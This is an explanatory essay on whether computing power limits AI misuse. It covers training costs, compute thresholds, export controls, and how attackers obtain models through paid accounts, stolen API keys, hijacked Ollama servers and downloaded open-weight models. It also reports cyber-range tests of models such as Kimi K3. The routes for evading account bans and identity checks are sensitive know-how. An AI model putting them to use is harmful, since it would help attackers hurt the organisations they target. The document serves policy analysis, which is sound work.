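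Besides the final run, a company also pays for the experiments it uses to learn how to make a large run succeed. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. That total includes both these experiments and the costs of serving customers. If a group spent its entire budget of $1 million on a single run, with no money left to fix mistakes, it could pay for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla's training used and about 1,300 times less than Astra's.

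### The case that compute decides capability

A gap that large makes chips seem the obvious thing to control, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this case most forcefully. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its score on standard benchmarks, and they add that scaling laws have held across fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, which suggests that they also believe compute drives capability.

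From this they conclude that restricting compute would substantially limit what terrorists and small hostile states can do, and that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". In their view, compute determines a model's capability much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its recipient, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they destroyed obsolete ones.

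Sastry and colleagues supply much of the practical case by arguing that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but they are more guarded about its importance. They credit the rise of deep learning around 2010–2012 to researchers who began training networks on graphics chips. But they observe that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as others already had, so this advance came from people. They say their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that needs unusually large amounts of compute, "admittedly biases our analysis" towards the conclusion that compute matters. They list narrow models that need little compute but have dangerous capabilities among the limits of their approach.

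The comparison with uranium fails in two ways that matter for misuse. First, every additional bomb needs more uranium, but a trained model can be copied with only a hard drive. Hendrycks and his co-authors account for this with separate measures to protect model weights from theft and to stop the public from misusing hosted models. Second, the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, while physics fixes the amount of fissile material needed for a given bomb design.

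### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation of 95% is very high, but it depends on comparing models that differ enormously in size. Suppose models are spread evenly over a millionfold range of compute (on a logarithmic scale) and their scores correlate with compute at 0.95. With the same amount of scatter, the correlation among models within a tenfold range would be only about 0.45. Compute is therefore a good guide to the difference between a toy model and a frontier model, but a much worse guide to which of two models of similar size is better at hacking. This matters to a regulator choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which are only a factor of ten apart.

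Other inputs grew over the same years as compute. The companies with the most chips also hired the best researchers, collected the best data and used the newest methods, so a simple correlation between compute and capability includes the effects of all of these. Scaling experiments are better evidence because researchers vary size and data deliberately, but they measure pretraining loss, which misses much of what happens later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of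 GPT-4 in pretraining, despite coming almost three years later, and that nearly all of the company's progress in between therefore came from later stages. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so this evidence weakens the case for judging capability by pretraining more than the case that compute matters.

None of this yet concerns harm. Write T for the compute that went into training a model, M for the model's quality and H for harm, as before. Then

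dH/dT = ∂H/∂M × dM/dT

The benchmark correlation is evidence about how much better a model gets with more training (dM/dT), but not about how much more damage an attacker does with a better model (∂H/∂M). That depends on the attacker's staff, materials and bank accounts. A model that writes better adds almost nothing for a gang whose current model already writes flawless phishing emails, but a better model may add a great deal for a group that cannot find software flaws at all. M is the quality of the best model the attacker can get, whoever trained it, so the attacker's own training compute could be irrelevant even if training compute completely determined capability.

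### Why the same capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects the older evidence on falling costs. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Two direct comparisons give similar rates. Training a program to classify the ImageNet photo collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

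Patel and Han measured more recent gains for language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training method and a public dataset, trained small models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a 1.9-fold gain each year. With cheaper chips as well, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. This helps small groups because improved datasets are free to download. But Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones.

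Many improvements in algorithms have the opposite bias. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that do little at small scale and a lot at large scale. For example, a hypothetical technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. An actor who can afford only small training runs therefore can't count on the rate of progress that a rich company measures in its large ones.

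Progress among the most capable models has recently sped up, though it is unclear how much of this comes from greater efficiency. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That seems plausible. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. In any case, the series mixes bigger runs with better methods, so it doesn't show how fast the computing power needed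 for a fixed capability is falling.

The price of using models has fallen faster than any of these estimates for training. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. These figures measure the cost of running existing models, so applying them to training would be a mistake. It would imply that the cost of training a $100 million capability falls to $3,500 after four years, which no evidence supports.

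Distillation also lowers the cost of catching up. A latecomer sends many questions to a model that already has the capability (the teacher), keeps the good answers, ideally with the reasoning written out, and trains another model (the student) to reproduce them. Training an existing open-weight model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens of answers would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about $250 of chip time at the prices above. The answers themselves would cost $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its work on the R1 model, published in January 2025. A 32-billion-weight student trained on R1's answers solved 73% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, while the same starting model solved 47% after extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation requires a teacher that already has the capability and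 will answer the questions, so it can't help the first developer to reach that capability.

With cheaper chips, better methods and better data together, a threefold fall each year is a reasonable round figure for training. A capability that costs $100 million today would then cost $100 million / 3⁴, or about $1.2 million, after four years. The result is sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
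|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| Threefold | $11 million | $1.2 million | $140,000 |
| Fourfold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run. They exclude the wages of people who know how to train a large model, which do not fall by a factor of three each year.

### First at the top, then further down

Pilz and colleagues built a small model of what falling costs do to the distribution of capabilities. An actor invests i dollars. The price of hardware turns this into a compute budget, b = fₕ(i), and the state of algorithms turns the budget into performance, p = fₐ(b). Putting the two together gives

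p = fₐ(fₕ(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is the overall efficiency with which money becomes performance. As chips and algorithms improve, f_c rises for every level of investment.

Improving efficiency has two effects. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A fixed amount of money also buys more performance each year, so actors who were already ahead advance further (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues suppose that some capability X appears once performance passes a certain level, and follow three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has long had more advanced capabilities.

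Invented numbers give an idea of the delays. Let X cost $300 million at today's efficiency, with costs falling threefold a year, and let the actors have $100 million, $1 million and $10,000. The large investor reaches X after one year, the company after 5.2 years and the individual after 9.4. When the company arrives, the large investor's $100 million buys as much performance as $30 billion would have bought at the start. In general, an actor whose budget is k times smaller than the leader's follows after

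delay = ln k / ln g

years, where g is the yearly factor by which costs fall. With g = 3, each tenfold difference in budget is worth about 2.1 years. Leaders have also been raising their spending much faster than anyone else, so they reach new capabilities sooner and the wait for everyone behind them gets longer.

Dangerous capabilities, such as finding serious software flaws or helping to design a pathogen, should spread in the same way, reaching the largest investors first and everyone else later. Pilz and colleagues see the delay as time to prepare, since the leading developer can warn governments and use its better model for defence, for example by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work everywhere. In biology, even a superior model may not find cures for an agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. A developer may also fail to notice what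 its model can do until the public already has it, which would leave no time to prepare.

Two other factors weaken the leader's advantage. First, performance on some tasks has a ceiling, and once the leader reaches it, others can catch up. Handwritten digit recognition reached its ceiling in the early 2000s, and plain phishing text probably has one too. Second, some dangerous capabilities may never need much computing power. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help design biological weapons.

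The delays in this example assume that everyone trains their own model. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper, since actors can also rent, download or steal a model, and in practice open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Training compute therefore largely determines who gets a dangerous capability first, but it is a poor predictor of who will have it a few years later.

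### Drawing a legal line in FLOP

The dispute over compute thresholds is largely about which of these two facts the law should follow. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, describes the threshold as still 10²⁵ and cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

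A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less accurate over time in two ways. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Astra is now at about 94 times that amount, so a threshold of 10²⁵ covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Better methods also let developers match GPT-4's abilities with far less compute, so equally capable models can now stay under the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

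In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which in 2024 outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model from 2023. By the 6ND rule, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴. Hooker also objects that FLOP counts leave out improvements made after training, such as letting a model reason for longer. If thresholds are kept, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

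Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts but disagree about what they imply. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that compute alone should not decide what precautions their developers must take. The AI Act partly works this way, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Pilz and colleagues also argue that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", because those risks appear first in their models. This is a good reason to monitor the frontier, but it does little to stop an attacker for whom last year's capabilities are enough.

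Compute thresholds are less strictly enforced than their precision implies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's rule and the former American one both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A developer could also stay below a threshold by using distillation or splitting a training run between several providers.

Gupta and Reddie see a more basic problem than the choice of number. They argue that American officials set out to prevent the use of AI as a weapon, never defined what that meant, and used compute as a stand-in because they could count chips and inspect shipments. Over time, restricting compute became the goal itself. They cite the January 2025 rule that limited exports of advanced chips and model weights worldwide. Within four months, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry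 and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales of powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Because the government had never specified which uses the controls were meant to stop, officials could loosen them without showing that those uses had become less likely.

Gupta and Reddie's counterexamples are military. Ukraine's forces run models with only millions of weights on small Nvidia boards about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun is meant for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither example comes close to a compute threshold. This is solid evidence that small models can be weapons, but it doesn't show that large general-purpose models add no danger, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that compute is irrelevant. They propose to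 define a weapon by an actor's intent or by a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, and to test for that directly. Evaluators would check whether a system can write a working exploit or propose a way to synthesise a toxic molecule, on both cheap and expensive hardware, and regulators would set chip limits based on the results. The drawback is that these tests can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate FLOP before a training run begins.

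AI companies have begun to discuss a measure that would account for better training methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would commit not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in methods and data, so a developer could not avoid the limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data on behalf of Anthropic but points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's response, that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of that later stage, which has its own alignment problems. Limits on either compute or loss apply to whoever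 trains the model, so they do not constrain an attacker who downloads a finished one.

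## How attackers obtain models and computing power

Most attackers use existing models instead of training their own. They pay a company to use its model, take over somebody else's account, or download an open-weight model and run it on chips they rent, hijack or buy.

### Paying for a company's service

The simplest way for attackers to get access to a model is to use an ordinary account, which lets their own software send requests through an API. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm's own heavy use of AI in early 2026 cost an average of about $5 per million tokens. At that price, a thousand-token phishing email costs half a cent. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper because any hosting business can run them and compete on price. In November 2026, *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) listed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at $0.54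 per million tokens written.

An attacker who uses a company's model through an account is more likely to lose the account than to run out of money, because the company can see what its customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. Both used Anthropic's model Claude for much of the work, and both broke into real systems before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic reports only the cases it caught and found most notable, so they don't show how many attackers keep their accounts.

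The hackers in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking.

### Using somebody else's account

Each API customer has a key, a long password that the company uses to identify whom to bill. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell the key, use it at the victim's expense, and carry out activity under the victim's name. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

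The cloud-security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. At $5 per million tokens, that would buy about 9 billion tokens a day, far more than most fraud groups could use. In January 2025, Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group over misuse of its Azure OpenAI services (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models*, 2025).

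By early 2026 the trade in stolen access had become commercial, according to Sysdig. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that one website offered stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. The discount suggests that permission to use these models is not hard to get. If it were, stolen access would sell for more than the official price, as tickets to a sold-out concert do. Most buyers could probably have opened an account themselves and wanted to save money or stay anonymous. Part of the discount reflects risk, because a stolen key can stop working at any moment and some sellers are frauds. Anthropic found one group that sold a different model as "discounted Claude" and whose software stole buyers' passwords.

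Attackers can use a stolen account only until its owner notices the bill or the company notices the traffic. When password-stealing malware let someone take over some Claude accounts in 2026, Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges, according to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026).

### Renting or buying chips for a downloaded model

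An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it unobserved for as long as they like, because there is no account to close and the developer cannot take the model back. But they need chips with enough memory to hold the weights.

The table assumes that the attacker compresses each weight to four bits, a common practice that somewhat reduces quality, and keeps a quarter of the memory free for the model's working data. The H100 price is the October 2026 transaction price from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The other prices are typical November listings from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

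| Hardware | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB10 (desktop-class chip) | 119 GB | $0.37 | $270 | 180 billion weights |
| One RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | $1.46 | $1,050 | 140 billion |
| One H100 (data-centre chip) | 80 GB | $2.74 | $1,970 | 120 billion |
| 24 H100s | 1,920 GB | $66 | $47,000 | 2.9 trillion |

The GB10 is cheap because it is slow. It reads its memory at less than a tenth of the H100's speed, but this hardly matters to a scammer who needs a few hundred emails an hour.

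Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need roughly the hardware in the last row of the table. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists one H100, without the server around it, at $25,000 to $35,000, so the chips would cost $600,000 to $840,000. For a person acting alone, compute is the limit on running K3 privately. A successful gang could afford the chips. One group in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data. Anyone willing to give up some privacy can also avoid buying chips by paying a hosting company per token.

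A smaller model, with 27 billion weights, takes up about 14 GB at four bits per weight and fits on the $3,000 gaming card from the password example. An attacker who owns that card pays no rental fees and leaves no logs on anyone else's machine, but is limited to a less capable model.

The recent chip shortage is a rough test of whether scarcity stops attackers. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Chips without a contract were sold out, and half the providers the firm asked could not supply 64 H100s or H200s. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* records a broader average price that stayed at about $2.80 an hour over those months, so the shortage mostly affected customers who wanted many chips under contract. The operations in Anthropic's report took place during and after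 the shortage, which evidently did not stop them. This is unsurprising, because the attackers paid by the token or used somebody else's key. The shortage may also have prevented some attacks that relied on rented chips, but nobody knows how many.

### Hijacking other people's machines

Some attackers use other people's computing power without paying for it. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, does not require a password unless the owner adds that protection. Michael Clark's *LLMjacking evolved* (2026), a report from Sysdig, says researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers, in more than 130 countries, that anyone on the internet can reach. On 12 June 2026, Clark's team watched someone use one of these servers for eight and a half hours to power an automated hacking tool. The tool connected again two days later for three more sessions. It was still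 in development, and every target was a practice machine on a private network. Clark acknowledges that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, though taking the computing power was not legitimate.

Attackers who hijack a server pay nothing for its compute because nobody meters or bills their use, but they can only run models that the owner's hardware can handle, and many owners have an ordinary computer. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not offer. Of the four open-weight models, three had 8 billion weights or fewer, and the fourth had 70 billion.

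### How long a frontier capability stays exclusive

All these routes give attackers either a model that a company sells or one that anyone can download. A company that refuses to sell its best model to attackers can deny them that level of capability only until someone releases an equally capable model for download.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated this delay for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about equally well and counts the months between their releases. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with difficulty ranging from technical novice to expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested models on a cyber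 range, a simulated company network on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. On the range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests.

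The headline range makes DeepSeek look a little better than it should. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats results from simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks. However, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so a determined attacker might get somewhat better performance from them.

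In the previous section, an individual with $10,000 who trained their own model reached a capability more than eight years after the large investor. If the same person downloads a model instead, they wait only four to seven months and spend nothing on training.

The lag only describes how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. At the earlier pace, open-weight equivalents would have appeared between August and November 2026.

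### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Kimi K3 came out three months after those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models:

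| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that achieved code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If an attacker is barred from the best models, a typical run stalls about halfway through the attack, at step 17 on average. Someone with hacking experience could take over from there. A novice inside the network would not know how to continue, but may already have found passwords worth selling.

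One complete run in ten means that a patient attacker can make up for a weaker model with more compute. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, but only two with a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The 10% estimate rests on a single success, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. That is true on the range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network defenders may stop the attacker after three or four clumsy attempts. Tests on the range also start with the attacker already inside the network.

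K3 did not achieve code execution in any of 41 tasks, which is the most reassuring result. Code execution, the most serious outcome of an exploit, means making the target run the attacker's own commands. Each task gave the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked it to build an attack. Without any successes, we can't estimate how much extra attempts would help, though 41 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. An attacker who depends on K3 would probably have to find a working browser exploit elsewhere.

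Many attackers do not need the best models. According to Anthropic, the operations it disrupted relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices whose owners had not installed updates. But the Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for building websites. The gap between K3 and the best models matters much more for attacks like these.

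The joint tests also understate what K3 offers an attacker relative to the American models. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. An attacker who chose a public American model over K3 would therefore get a more capable model, but one that would often refuse to help.

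*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attacks in one of the company's test suites. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026. K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest suite, which requires models to find new flaws in real software.

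### Short of chips or short of permission

Ten thousand chips don't give an attacker who has K3 access to a better model. If the attacker could do more harm only by using a better model that a company withholds, the bottleneck is access to that model rather than computing power.

The clearest documented case is a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. It found a way to steal keys from one AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed according to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in reporting that its defences held. The group was not short of compute, because it had switched its work to the stolen keys as soon as it had them. It could already use ordinary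 models at a victim's expense, so the trouble it took to get the unreleased one suggests that it wanted a better model.

Restricting access to capable models works only while few organisations have them. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can screen their customers, and that publishing a model like K3 breaks this assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, Moonshot, but his argument does not depend on that affiliation. Access is ultimately scarce because training compute is scarce. If a gang could train its own equivalent of Mythos for $1 million, it would not need Anthropic to sell it access.

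Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also weaken restrictions on access. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 does so much better on general tests than at hacking. Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation, but if it is right, refusing dangerous requests helps prevent misuse of future copies of the model as well as misuse by current customers.

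### Can policy make chips scarce for attackers?

A control on chips can make computing power a bottleneck where it wasn't one before, but only for actors who need more chips than the control allows. If a government could limit every unlicensed buyer to 100 H100s, the limit would not affect a scammer with one card or a gang running K3 on 24. It would stop a developer from training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within three months, which would take about 3,200 H100s. Training at Astra's scale in the same time would take about 300,000.

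American export controls target the last two by restricting sales to China and other listed countries. Their strictness has varied within 2026. In January the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule under which the government reviews licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

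Smugglers have kept supplying some chips to China. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

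Such quantities are too small to matter much to someone racing to the frontier, but they are very large for someone who wants to commit fraud. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case held about 1,040. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take about four months to train a model at the EU's threshold and more than 30 years to train one on Astra's scale. But each server has enough memory to run its own copy of K3.

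Export controls could still reduce ordinary crime indirectly, because they constrain the Chinese developers who release the leading open-weight models. If a chip shortage delays the next model like K3 by three months, attackers who rely on downloaded models wait three months longer. The lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force, but it might have shrunk further without them. Kratsios also alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If so, the controls caused less delay than was intended.

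Renting chips abroad avoids the need to smuggle them. Export rules long covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, of also diverting restricted chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require extra licensing. The January rule already required exporters with individual licences to list remote users from eight places, including China,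 Russia and North Korea (PolicyRisk, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*).

These rules cover particular countries, but a more general proposal would make cloud providers check every customer's identity, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended this to improve oversight of frontier development and close gaps in export controls. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and looked into anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists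 the rule as proposed but not enacted. A less demanding bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Identity checks work better for large customers than for small ones. Someone who wants 3,000 chips for three months must sign a contract for about $18 million at October's prices, and the provider can reasonably ask who they are and what they are building. A fraudster who rents one H100 for a month spends about $2,000 and is hard to tell apart from a graduate student. Criminals also have practice getting through these checks. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model kept a stock of accounts that had already passed identity verification at exchanges and marketplaces. The hacktivist who attacked 42 organisations worked entirely through stolen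 keys, so checking the account holder would have identified a victim.

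## Running a model for longer: what more computing power buys in cyberattacks

An attacker who has a model and somewhere to run it must still decide how long to let it work. Hacking tools built on language models work in a loop in which the model proposes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. Every round uses tokens, and the attacker can stop after a hundred rounds or ten thousand. Several groups have measured how much the extra rounds help, and their results are the strongest evidence that a shortage of computing power can limit harm.

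### Replacing training with running time

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb for how far a longer run can stand in for a better-trained model:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a user spends ten times as much inference compute on a task, the result improves about as much as if the developer had used five times as much compute in pretraining (10⁰·⁷). The studies Ord draws on put this exponent between 0.5 and 1. At 0.7, a user whose model had a tenth of the pretraining compute needs about 27 times as much inference compute to make up the difference, and one whose model had a hundredth needs about 720 times as much.

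Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing power to run the model. If a serious attack takes a hundred times as many tokens as an ordinary request, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many attacks as ordinary requests at once. Ord concluded that if progress came mainly from running models for longer, stolen and open-weight models would become less dangerous, because most of the cost would be in running them.

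Ord also describes a limit to this rule. Many ways of using extra inference reached a plateau, where more tokens no longer improved performance, and raising it took new research. Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer and when the task takes people a long time. Hacking meets both conditions, since a command either runs on the target or doesn't, and an expert may need days to work through a company's network. But Ord's argument applies to hacking only up to the plateau, and experiments are needed to find where that is.

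### Single tasks with up to 50 million tokens

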